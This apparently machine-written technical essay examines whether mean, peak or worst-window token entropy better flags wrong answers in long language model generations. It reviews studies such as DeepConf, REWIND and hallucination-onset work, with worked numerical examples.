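# Using extreme value statistics to flag rare failure moments in long model generations

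## Token-level uncertainty and the case for watching the worst moment

A large language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities give a running measure of the model's uncertainty, which researchers use to guess which answers are wrong without checking the answers themselves. A long answer produces thousands of readings, which someone has to reduce to a single number before deciding whether to trust the answer. Researchers usually take the average, but they can instead take the worst reading, on the theory that a long answer tends to go wrong in one place. Extreme value theory is the statistics of such worst readings, and hydrologists use it to estimate floods and banks use it to estimate rare losses. With language models, it might let researchers flag high readings with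 a known rate of false alarms.

### From probabilities to token scores

A generation is the whole text that a model writes in reply to one prompt, including any written reasoning. At each position, the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing exp(z) for each logit z by the sum of these exponentials over the vocabulary. The software then draws one token from that distribution, or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each distribution therefore depends on all the text before it, including any mistakes.

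A token score assigns a number to each position, with higher numbers meaning worse. To illustrate the common scores, suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens: Canberra with probability 0.70, Sydney 0.20, Melbourne 0.08 and Perth 0.02.

Token entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out the distribution is. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the four cities, the terms are 0.25, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08, so H is 0.85 nats. If Canberra had probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H would be 0.17. Four equal probabilities would give log 4, or 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. The maximum is always the logarithm of the vocabulary size (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026, *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*), which is about 11.9 nats for 150,000 tokens.

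The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a generated token is minus the log of the probability that the model gave it. The NLL is 0.36 for Canberra, 1.61 for Sydney and 3.91 for Perth, while the entropy at that position is 0.85 whichever city appears. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of failure monitoring for robot-control models, makes the same distinction between the two scores. Entropy is the average NLL over many draws from the distribution, so an unlikely token raises the NLL without changing the entropy at that position. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.98 and outputs it, both scores are low even though the answer is wrong.

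Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use top-k confidence, which is the average negative log-probability of the k most likely tokens. With k = 3, the example gives (0.36 + 1.61 + 2.53) / 3 = 1.50. The value rises when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other top-k tokens get almost none and their negative logs grow. The 0.97 distribution, for example, gives 3.08. Using the measure as a token score therefore requires flipping its sign.

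A trained probe uses the model's internal state instead of its output. At each token, the model computes a list of thousands of numbers, the hidden state h, and a linear probe turns it into a score, σ(w·h + b). Training fits the weights w and b to labelled examples, and σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1. In a simplified example with a hidden state of (1.0, 0.4, 1.5), weights (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and b = −1, the sum is 1.4 and the score is 0.80. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. Their labels came from a second language model with web search, and a human annotator agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 50. A probe can in principle detect an error that doesn't show up in the output probabilities, but training it requires labelled examples.

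Most tokens have very low entropy. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens of reasoning on competition mathematics from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the top 0.5% of tokens in two large collections of mathematical reasoning start at about 1.55 and 1.60 nats. Averages over whole texts are therefore low. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) measured averages between 0.09 and 0.56 nats when small models wrote their own reasoning. The lowest 60% of tokens add almost nothing to the total, according to *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), so even the average largely reflects the high-entropy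 tokens.

### One number for a whole generation

Suppose every token in a 20-token generation scores 0.1, except for an isolated 2.4 and, several tokens later, a run of 1.2, 1.8 and 1.5. Four ways of reducing these scores to one number give quite different results.

| Summary | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of the token scores divided by the number of tokens | 0.425 |
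| Peak | highest token score | 2.4 |
| Worst window | highest average over w consecutive tokens (here w = 3) | 1.5 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | average of the highest 10% of token scores (here two tokens) | 2.1 |

Peak uncertainty is measured at a single token, while the worst window covers a run of tokens. The difference matters if one odd word usually doesn't signal a failure. *EDIS* (2026) reports that wrong solutions from a small mathematics model tend to show sustained rises in entropy over consecutive tokens, and 1.7 to 3.6 times as many spikes as correct solutions.

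The mean and the peak are standard baselines. *HD-NDEs* (2025) lists both for NLL and for entropy. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists both for probe scores, along with the worst window, which it calls "max of rolling means". Other terminology is inconsistent. *EAGer* (2025) uses "peak entropy" for an average over a text's highest-entropy tokens, so it should be grouped with the mean of the worst tenth (known in finance as expected shortfall). Fu and colleagues also average a worst tenth, but of windows that are each 1,024 or 2,048 tokens long.

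Any single summary statistic loses information. When Villani and colleagues removed the difference in mean entropy between hallucinated and faithful answers, the shape of what remained still helped distinguish the two. Their detector combines mean and peak entropy.

Researchers mostly compare summaries by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 reached 0.87 on long answers. Semantic entropy, which takes more compute and measures how far the meanings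 of several sampled answers differ, reached 0.71.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An alarm also needs a threshold, and its operator needs a false-alarm budget, which is the largest share of sound generations that the alarm may flag. An alarm can be useless despite a respectable AUROC if the highest scores belong to sound generations.

### The argument for the worst moment

Flagging a generation by its peak token score relies on four assumptions: a failure begins in a short stretch of text, the token score rises there, averaging over the whole generation hides the rise, and sound generations seldom reach the same peak. Some of these assumptions are better supported than others.

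There is decent evidence, at least in mathematics, that failures begin in a short stretch. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model into segments and had Gemini 3 Pro judge each one, with human checks. Of the failed attempts, 43.5% contained exactly one invalid segment. The labelling rule probably explains some of this concentration, because each step is judged against the steps before it, so a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake can still pass. Factual errors can be narrower still. Obeso and colleagues point out that in "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The argument for watching the worst moment doesn't cover answers that are vague from start to finish, because they have no short stretch where the failure begins.

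Zhu and colleagues found that the average entropy of a segment jumps at the onset of failure, relative to nearby segments. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern within a single sentence, where the model places Praia, the capital of Cape Verde, in Portugal. A score computed from the model's hidden states starts high, settles, and then spikes at the word "Portugal". Confident errors are a serious exception because the score doesn't rise, so no choice of summary can flag them. Fu and colleagues name high confidence on incorrect reasoning as a key limitation of their method.

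Averaging uncertainty over a long generation can hide a brief failure. Suppose 2,000 tokens have a mean entropy of 0.30 nats. If ten of them jump from 0.30 to 3.0, the mean becomes (1,990 × 0.30 + 10 × 3.0) / 2,000 = 0.3135, a rise of 0.0135. In general, if k of T tokens each rise by d, the mean rises by kd/T, so doubling the length halves the rise. If token entropies vary independently with a standard deviation of, say, 0.6 nats, chance alone would move the mean of 2,000 tokens by about 0.013, as much as the failure does.

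The worst ten-token window in this example averages 3.0 however long the text is. The other summaries can dilute the failure. If all the remaining tokens were at exactly 0.30, the mean of the worst tenth would be only 0.435, because the worst tenth holds 200 tokens and just ten of them are bad. The window also has to be about as short as the failure, since a 2,048-token window would cover the whole text and do no better than the mean.

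*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports a severe case of dilution. Its probes scan prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks, so the text comes from users rather than a model, but the aggregation problem is the same. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% when the harmful request sat inside a very long prompt full of code. Taking the maximum of a rolling average instead cut the misses on long prompts to 1.73%, but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%.

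Dilution is only a limited objection to the mean, because a failure can affect much of a text. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from a 7-billion-parameter model. Mean entropy averaged 0.177 nats in correct answers and 0.371 in incorrect ones. The ten-token burst in the example would produce a gap that wide only in a text of about 140 tokens, so entropy was probably raised over much of each wrong answer. The mean also ranked those answers better than the peak did.

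The weakest premise is that sound generations seldom reach the same peak entropy. In the data of Ding and colleagues, the peak averaged 3.787 nats in incorrect answers and 3.147 in correct ones. A correct answer therefore normally contains a token at about 3 nats, the level used to represent a failure in the arithmetic above. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) looked at individual traces from Qwen3-8B and likewise could not tell good reasoning from bad by inspecting the entropy peaks.

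Much of the entropy in a generation has little to do with doubt about substance. Wang and colleagues found that the tokens with the highest average entropy are often connectives such as "wait", "however" and "thus". A new thought can begin in many acceptable ways. Papamichalis and Ruane split the entropy at a position into three parts: whether to write a connective or formatting mark, which one to write, and what the content should be. In their constructed example, the uncertainty about content is 0.08 nats at a boundary between thoughts and 1.34 nats in the middle of a calculation, yet total entropy is higher at the boundary. In models with mathematical or distilled training, connectives and formatting drove the entropy of 26 to 41% of the tokens in the top fifth by entropy. Discarding those tokens outright would be a mistake, because in one distilled model the choice of connective carried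 more than one bit of information about the first content token after it.

The same score can also mean different things in different contexts. *LoRU* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's confidence in the same answer with and without the preceding reasoning, across 1,042 two-step chains. Confidence was higher with the reasoning in 63.7% of them, and such shifts appeared even when the reasoning contained a mistake. *LoRU* therefore ranks each token against the tokens just before it, so a score stands out only if it is high relative to theirs. Length is a further complication, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high peak.

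### Three kinds of tail

The "tail" of a distribution is its sparse far end, and three different distributions come up in this subject.

At every position, the next-token distribution has a tail of many thousands of tokens that get almost no probability. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) found in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* that ranked logits decrease roughly linearly with the logarithm of rank. The r-th most likely token therefore has a probability roughly proportional to 1/r^α, with α between about 1.4 and 1.7 in trained models. Two common sampling rules cut off this tail before drawing a token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p.

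Each position in a single generation has one token score, and the few highest of these thousands of scores also form a tail. The argument for watching the worst moment is about this tail.

Then there is the tail over many prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the probability that a given prompt elicits a given bad behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For most prompts it is minute, and much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts where it is highest. A tail over prompts concerns which requests are dangerous, and has no bearing on where in a reply the trouble starts. (To add to the confusion, the "tail confidence" of Fu and colleagues is an average over the last 2,048 tokens of a text, so "tail" there just means the end.)

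### What extreme value theory promises

Suppose an operator has peak scores from 1,000 failure-free generations and a false-alarm budget of one in 10,000. The operator can't set the threshold by counting, because 1,000 scores are too few to show how high a one-in-10,000 score would be. Extreme value theory makes it possible to extrapolate. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution takes one of a few known shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like, so one can fit that shape to the highest observations and estimate the probability of values rarer than any yet observed. The main tools are the generalized extreme value distribution, for the highest value in a block of observations, and the generalized Pareto distribution, for the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold. Jones and colleagues tried this kind of extrapolation over prompts, fitting a line through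 the ten highest values on a transformed scale. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. They warn that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the sample, and that the sample may be too small to reach the true tail.

Fitting a tail doesn't improve the score itself. If one fixed curve converts every peak into a probability, the generations stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. The fit gives the operator a threshold with a stated error rate. If successful generations peak nearly as high as failed ones, the alarm would miss most failures even if that rate were accurate.

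## Does the peak predict a wrong answer better than the average?

The peak usually doesn't predict a wrong answer better than the average. In a comparison on the same answers to competition mathematics problems, mean entropy identified wrong answers better than peak entropy did. On short factual questions, adding the peak to the mean helps slightly. In long reasoning, confidence in the least confident passage predicts errors about as well as average confidence over the whole text, and software can act on it before the model has finished writing.

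The result depends largely on which answers a study compares. Suppose a model answers an easy problem and a hard problem 20 times each. A score that reflects only difficulty will separate right from wrong fairly well across all 40 answers, because most of the wrong ones come from the hard problem. An operator could use that score to decide which requests need a human check, but not to choose among the 20 answers to the hard problem.

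### Peak and mean entropy on the same answers

In the most direct comparison, Ding and colleagues summarized the token entropy of each of the 9,951 non-empty answers in their mathematics data in three ways.

| Summary | Average in wrong answers relative to right ones | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1.20 times | 0.677 (0.660–0.694) |
| Largest rise from one token to the next | 1.39 times | 0.724 (0.711–0.736) |
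| Mean | 2.10 times | 0.746 (0.731–0.760) |

The intervals for the peak and the mean, computed by resampling whole problems, don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the peak's AUROC may come from differences in generation length.

The largest rise from one token to the next predicts a wrong answer nearly as well as the mean does. This measure gives a token at the peak of an uncertain passage a lower value than an equally high token that follows a confident one. Comparing each token with the one before it therefore seems to remove some of the noise that makes the peak a worse predictor.

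These AUROCs pair answers to different problems, so difficulty accounts for part of them. It can't account for all of the mean's performance. The model answered 463 of the 500 problems correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. In 88% of these, the wrong answers had higher mean entropy than the right ones, and the median excess was 84%. (Each figure pools all the right or all the wrong answers to a problem, which makes the comparison easier than telling two single answers apart.)

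Wrong answers also had higher entropy on problems that the model usually solved, but lower entropy on problems that it nearly always got wrong. Entropy is thus better suited to catching occasional slips than consistent failures.

*EAGer* reports a result that looks better for the peak, but it concerns prompts, not individual answers. The experiment sampled 32 answers per prompt from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on math, science and coding benchmarks. For each answer, it averaged the token entropies at or above the 99.9th percentile, which are roughly the ten highest in a 10,000-token answer. These near-peak values, averaged over each prompt's answers, had a correlation of about −0.55 with the pass rate, the share of the 32 answers that were correct. A linear fit would therefore account for about 30% of the variation in pass rates (0.55 squared is about 0.30).

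Hard prompts tend to produce high peaks, but the wrong answers to a given prompt may not peak higher than the right ones. We also can't tell from a correlation for the peak alone whether it predicts wrong answers better than the mean does.

### Using the peak to choose where to start again

The mean gives no indication of where to intervene in an answer, so the peak can be useful even if it ranks answers less well. Ding and colleagues built a controller, REWIND, that uses the peak to decide how much of an answer to discard and rewrite. It works in five steps:

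1. Find the token with the highest entropy.
2. Look back up to five tokens from it and choose the steepest one-step rise in entropy.
3. Search the ten tokens before that point for a delimiter, such as a full stop or a line break, and cut just after it. If there is no delimiter, cut at the rise itself.
4. Have the model rewrite everything after the cut.
5. Compare the old and new endings, and keep the new one with a probability that depends on how likely the model makes each of them.

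In the last step, the controller adds up α log p − log q over the length that the two endings share. Here p is the model's probability for a token, q is the token's probability under the sampling rule that produced it, and α is 4. The controller accepts the new ending with probability min(1, r), where log r is the new ending's total minus the old one's. A large α favours endings to which the model gives high probability, so the test can still accept a wrong ending if its probability is high.

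The look-back assumes that a model may become uncertain between two readings of a problem slightly before its entropy peaks. To test this, the researchers varied where the rewrite starts. Their baseline already tries ten rewrites from random positions in each block of text, and every other variant below adds one more per block.

| Where the extra rewrite starts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No extra rewrite | 72.6% |
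| Random delimiter anywhere in the text | 73.2% |
| At the peak | 74.2% |
| Random position in the few tokens up to the peak | 75.2% |
| Steepest rise in the few tokens up to the peak | 77.6% |

Rewriting from the peak solved only five more problems out of 500 than rewriting from a random delimiter. That gap could easily be chance, since even the full method fixed 46 problems and broke 21 in an average run compared with the baseline. Rewriting from the steepest rise solved 17 more problems than rewriting from the peak, which is a more convincing difference. The peak seems to show roughly where to cut, but not the best exact place. The benchmark doesn't label where errors begin, so we can't tell from the gains whether the cut fell before the actual mistake.

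Manual inspection also found that in 7.6% of all problems, the model made a confident error without a marked entropy spike. In another 14.8%, there was a spike but rewriting didn't fix the answer. These two groups make up all of REWIND's remaining failures, so about a third of those failures gave no usable signal.

*EAGer* also explores alternatives at high-entropy tokens. When a token's entropy passes a threshold, the software splits the text into two continuations that begin with the two most likely tokens. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3-4B had a pass rate of 61% with this branching and 62% with ordinary parallel sampling, which generates more tokens.

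### Adding the peak to the mean

Villani and colleagues combined the two summaries in what they call the Calibrated Entropy Score:

CES = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(peak entropy))

F₀(z) is the share of tokens in a reference collection whose entropy is at most z. It turns each entropy into a percentile, which puts the mean and the peak on the same scale. An answer with its mean at the 80th percentile and its peak at the 97th scores √(0.80 × 0.97), or 0.88. An answer with its mean at the 60th percentile and its peak at the 99th scores 0.77, despite the higher peak.

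The peak affects the score less as answers get longer. If token entropies were independent draws from the reference distribution, the highest of m draws would on average fall at percentile m/(m + 1), which is about 91% for ten tokens and 99.95% for 2,000. In a long answer, the peak's factor is therefore close to 1 whether or not anything went wrong, and the score ranks answers almost exactly as the mean does.

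The test covered ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. A language model labelled each answer as faithful or hallucinated. The score's median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for mean entropy. In paired comparisons, its advantage was about 0.007, which was statistically significant but would make little difference in practice.

The results vary somewhat between tasks. On DROP, where a model has to read a passage and then count, sort or calculate, the combined score matched or beat mean entropy for all ten models, by 0.013 on average, perhaps because the answers there depend on a single number. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, the combined score was 0.013 to 0.023 lower than mean entropy for three of the four OpenAI models.

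An ablation compared 44 ways of combining the mean, median, maximum and quartiles, by ordinary or geometric averaging. The geometric mean of the mean and maximum had the best average rank. The ranking used the same 80 experiments as the reported results, so the winner probably looks a little better than it would on new data.

They also built the reference distribution, F₀, from the same 500 answers they scored. This overlap probably matters less, since F₀ only rescales the two summaries. Replacing half of the reference tokens with tokens from hallucinated answers changed the median AUROC by 0.0002.

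A more serious limitation is that the median answer was only 4 to 15 tokens long. In a five-token answer, one uncertain token raises the mean by a fifth of its excess over the other tokens, so the mean and the peak give much the same information. The experiments therefore can't test the main argument for the peak, which is about long texts.

Villani and colleagues simulated longer texts by drawing tokens at random from their pools of faithful and hallucinated answers. Both kinds of error fell below one in 1,000 once the texts reached 1,000 tokens. But every token of a bad answer came from the hallucinated pool, so the failure was spread evenly over the text, which is the case that suits the mean best.

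### The worst window of a long solution

Fu and colleagues worked with much longer texts. Their method, DeepConf, uses top-k confidence, so low values are bad. If Cᵢ is the confidence at token i, the confidence of a window is the average over the n tokens up to that point:

Gᵢ = (Cᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ + … + Cᵢ) / n

The worst window of a solution is the smallest Gᵢ. The worst tenth is the average of the lowest 10% of the Gᵢ. Because the windows overlap, a single bad passage can produce many of these low values.

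The researchers used these measures to improve voting. For each problem, they drew 512 solutions from a pool of 4,096, kept the most confident 10% or 90%, and weighted each one's vote on the answer by its confidence. They repeated the draw 64 times. The benchmarks were mostly mathematics competitions, including HMMT (the Harvard-MIT tournament) and BRUMO (Brown University's olympiad).

For DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, a vote weighted by mean confidence got 69.9% of answers right, and keeping only the best 10% of solutions, ranked by confidence in their worst tenth, raised this to 79.5%. For GPT-OSS-120B on BRUMO 2025, the same change lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 82.9%. Both comparisons change the confidence measure and the filter at once. An appendix to the paper separates the two by also applying the 10% filter to mean confidence.

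| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Mean confidence | Worst tenth | Worst window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 84.3% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 74.0% | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BRUMO 2025 | 86.7% | 85.7% | 82.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Average over 23 model-benchmark pairs | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

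All columns except the plain vote keep the best 10% of solutions, and the windows are 2,048 tokens long. On DeepSeek-8B, mean confidence did better than either local measure, and the whole improvement came from the filter. Without the filter, weighting the votes by the mean, the worst tenth or the worst window left average accuracy at 83.0%, the same as a plain vote.

Across 23 pairs of model and benchmark, the worst window beats the mean by half a point on average. That lead comes entirely from GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2025, where the worst window is ahead by 11.7 points. Over the other 22 pairs, the average difference is almost exactly zero. The worst window did better in 11 of the 23 pairs, the mean did better in ten, and they tied in two.

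The exceptional pair may still show a real strength of filtering by the worst window. Filtering can backfire when a model's most confident solutions agree on a wrong answer, and in this case filtering by the worst window did far less harm than filtering by the mean, though slightly worse than not filtering at all. Each of these competitions has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and drawing from the same pool 64 times doesn't remove the noise from having so few problems.

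### Stopping a solution early

The worst window has a clear advantage over the mean when software has to decide during generation whether to stop. The lowest confidence seen so far can't rise as the model writes more. Once it drops below a threshold, the finished solution is certain to fail the same test, so the software can stop immediately. The mean doesn't provide this certainty, because a low running mean can still recover.

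For each new prompt, DeepConf first has the model write 16 complete solutions and records the confidence of each solution's worst window. The strict version sets the stopping threshold at the 90th percentile of these 16 values, and the lenient version sets it at the 10th. DeepConf then stops any further solution as soon as its latest window falls below the threshold. It stops requesting solutions once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote.

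On AIME 2024 with DeepSeek-8B, stopping solutions under the strict threshold cut generated tokens by 57%. Also stopping the vote on agreement increased the reduction to 78%, and accuracy rose from 86.7% to 92.5%. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the strict version lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The lenient version used 16 to 59% fewer tokens across models and benchmarks, with almost no change in accuracy.

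This threshold isn't set to give a known false-alarm rate. The strict version is meant to discard about 90% of solutions to every prompt, including prompts that the model always answers correctly. That is acceptable when hundreds of other solutions remain for the vote, but not when a user is waiting for a single answer. Setting the threshold separately for each prompt removes the effect of differences in difficulty, but it requires generating 16 complete solutions per prompt.

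### Which part of the text carries the signal

A worst-window score doesn't record where in the solution the window falls. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) tested whether that loses information in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a solution was correct. Its input was up to the last 2,048 confidence values of the solution, in order, without the question or the text. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model generated 128 solutions for each question, and none of the 300 test questions in each benchmark were used for training.

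NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than the worst tenth on all three benchmarks, even when the researchers chose the best window length for the worst tenth. The order of the readings therefore seems to contain information that the worst tenth leaves out. However, the comparison favours NeuralConf, which was trained on labelled answers, while the worst tenth involves no training. The comparison also doesn't show whether the worst tenth is better than the mean.

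The gains almost disappeared in voting.

| Voting method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Worst tenth, best 10% of solutions | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Worst tenth, best 90% of solutions | 93.7% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| NeuralConf weights | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

Out of 300 questions per benchmark, NeuralConf got about two more right than a plain vote on GSM8K, one more on MATH and two more on MMLU, whose questions here cover science, mathematics and computing. Ranking solutions by their worst tenth and keeping only the top 10% reduced the number of correct answers on MMLU by 25. Liu and colleagues attribute this poor result to the small number of solutions left to vote, about 13 of 128, compared with 51 in the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

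Short windows near the end of a solution separated right answers from wrong ones better than earlier windows did. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their voting experiments. With a 10% filter, confidence over the last tenth of each solution gave an average accuracy of 84.6%, slightly above the worst window. Confidence over the first tenth gave 81.9%, below a plain vote. Uncertainty at the start may only reflect the choice of an approach to the problem. Uncertainty near the answer is more worrying, but a measure that takes the worst value from anywhere in the text treats both the same.

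*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) includes DeepConf and mean confidence as baselines for a different method. With eight answers per question from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, DeepConf scored 33.4% on GSM8K, mean confidence 32.2% and a plain vote 31.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, DeepConf scored 16.8%, mean confidence 14.7% and the plain vote 16.2%. With four answers per question, mean confidence scored slightly higher than DeepConf on MMLU-Pro. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes sampling less random, raised the plain vote on GSM8K from 31.6% to 41.3%, a much larger change than any of these differences.

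### Scoring a solution by its worst step

A similar question arises with verifiers of reasoning steps, which are separate models trained to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. The score for the whole solution is usually the lowest step score, the product of the step scores, their average or the last one.

The case for using the lowest score is stronger for step-by-step correctness scores than for token entropy, because a single invalid step is usually enough to ruin a proof or calculation where every step depends on the one before. For example, one solution might have ten steps that each have a 0.9 chance of being correct, and another might have nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2. The averages are 0.90 and 0.91, so averaging ranks the second slightly higher despite its weak step. The lowest scores are 0.9 and 0.2, which puts the first solution ahead. The products, 0.35 and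 0.18, give the same order as the lowest scores but also penalise the first solution for having ten slightly doubtful steps.

The last step's score can also predict a wrong answer if the verifier processes everything up to that point and lowers its score after an earlier mistake. If it scores the last step without the earlier steps, a correct deduction from a false premise will pass.

Taking the worst score makes sense when each score estimates the chance of an error. Token entropy isn't such an estimate, because high entropy often reflects a choice of wording. The poor results for peak entropy therefore don't count against taking the worst score from a good verifier or probe.

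### A single token or a passage

A peak and a worst window differ in how they respond to an isolated spike. In the earlier example, a failure raises ten tokens from 0.30 to 3.0 nats. Suppose one harmless connective also rises 3 nats above the background.

| Window length | Rise from the connective | Rise from the failure | Chance variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
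| 10 tokens | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.19 |
| 2,048 tokens | 0.0015 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

At a single token, the harmless connective looks worse than the failure. A ten-token window separates them easily. A 2,048-token window hides both.

Real solutions don't seem to follow this example closely. In Fu and colleagues' voting experiments, shorter windows did worse. With a 10% filter, average accuracy fell from 84.4% at 2,048 tokens to 84.0% at 1,024 and 83.5% at 512. Failures lasting only ten tokens should barely show up in windows this long. The low confidence in failed solutions probably persists for hundreds of tokens, perhaps because the model continues to have difficulty after the original mistake.

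A "worst window" in these experiments is also much longer than a moment. The reported token totals imply that average solutions to the competition problems ran from about 13,000 to 29,000 tokens, depending on the model and the contest, so a 2,048-token window covers 7 to 16% of a typical solution. Success at that scale doesn't support flagging a text for one bad token, or even one bad sentence.

Liu and colleagues also tried much shorter windows, from four tokens upwards, when averaging the worst tenth. AUROC fell as the windows grew from short to moderate, then rose again towards 2,048 tokens. The rise at long lengths fits the voting results. The good results at very short lengths probably have a different cause. A tenth of all four-token windows includes much of a solution's high-entropy text, and those tokens also dominate the mean, so averaging the worst tenth may be closer to taking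 the mean than the peak.

For ranking finished answers to mathematics problems, the mean is the safer default, and the peak adds at most a little, on short answers that depend on one or two tokens. The peak is more useful for choosing roughly where to rewrite or branch. The worst long window suits systems that generate many solutions and abandon the weak ones early. A short window is best suited to the setting Kramár and colleagues studied, where a trained probe is used to detect a harmful request inside a very long prompt. In that setting, the harmful passage is brief, the surrounding text is harmless, and the score measures harm directly rather than the model's uncertainty about wording.

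## Where the peak falls relative to the error

Token scores tend to rise where an error begins, but the highest score in a generation is often somewhere else. Sound reasoning also has high peaks, usually where the model could continue in many acceptable ways. Some errors come with no rise, so the peak in those generations is unrelated to the failure.

### Where reasoning goes wrong

Zhu and colleagues split each solution at blank lines, so a segment is roughly a paragraph. They counted a failure onset wherever an invalid segment followed a valid one. Over 85% of onsets came in the first 30% of the text.

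Failed solutions also had many more segments than successful ones, and most of the extra text came after the onset. It was usually coherent reasoning from a false premise. The extra length makes onsets look earlier when their position is measured as a fraction of the solution. Suppose a model goes wrong after 1,000 tokens. That onset is a third of the way through a 3,000-token solution, but only a tenth of the way through a 10,000-token one.

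The entropy spike at the onset is a rise in the average over a segment, so it supports watching a window more than a single token. Invalid segments had higher average entropy than valid ones (p < 0.001), with a long upper tail. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure how much the two groups overlap, so we can't infer from it how often the segment with the highest entropy is the one with the error.

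Zhu and colleagues also restarted failed solutions from the last valid segment. In more than 20% of cases, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer, so the model could still have solved the problem from that point. Restarting from the beginning would presumably also produce some correct answers.

They then built a controller, GUARD, which checks the first token after each paragraph break. If its entropy is above the 90th percentile of the entropies so far, GUARD generates three 200-token continuations: an ordinary one, one that starts with "Wait," and one that starts with "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the one with the lowest mean entropy. GUARD also ends the reasoning if the model writes "Wait" in the last fifth of its 10,000-token budget.

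GUARD raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the rule for ending the reasoning, accuracy was 53.0%. Intervening at high-entropy tokens therefore added only 1.7 points by itself, which is weak evidence that these tokens mark the errors.

### The first token of a hallucination

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied factual errors token by token. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with labels for the hallucinated passages, and recomputed the logits of Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens. For each position within a passage, they measured how well entropy separated the tokens there from tokens outside any hallucination.

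The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first hallucinated token and only slightly above 0.5 for later ones in all four models. The rise is brief because each new token depends on the text so far. Suppose a summary places a meeting in Budapest when the source doesn't name a city. Many city names are plausible at the first token, where the model writes "Buda". After that, "pest" is almost certain, and a later mention of Hungary would be unsurprising.

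An AUROC of 0.8 isn't high enough to make the first hallucinated token the likely peak. It means a randomly chosen sound token has higher entropy than the first hallucinated one 20% of the time. In an answer with 150 sound tokens, about 30 would on average score higher. The result also varied widely between answers, so the first hallucinated token stands out in some and hardly at all in others.

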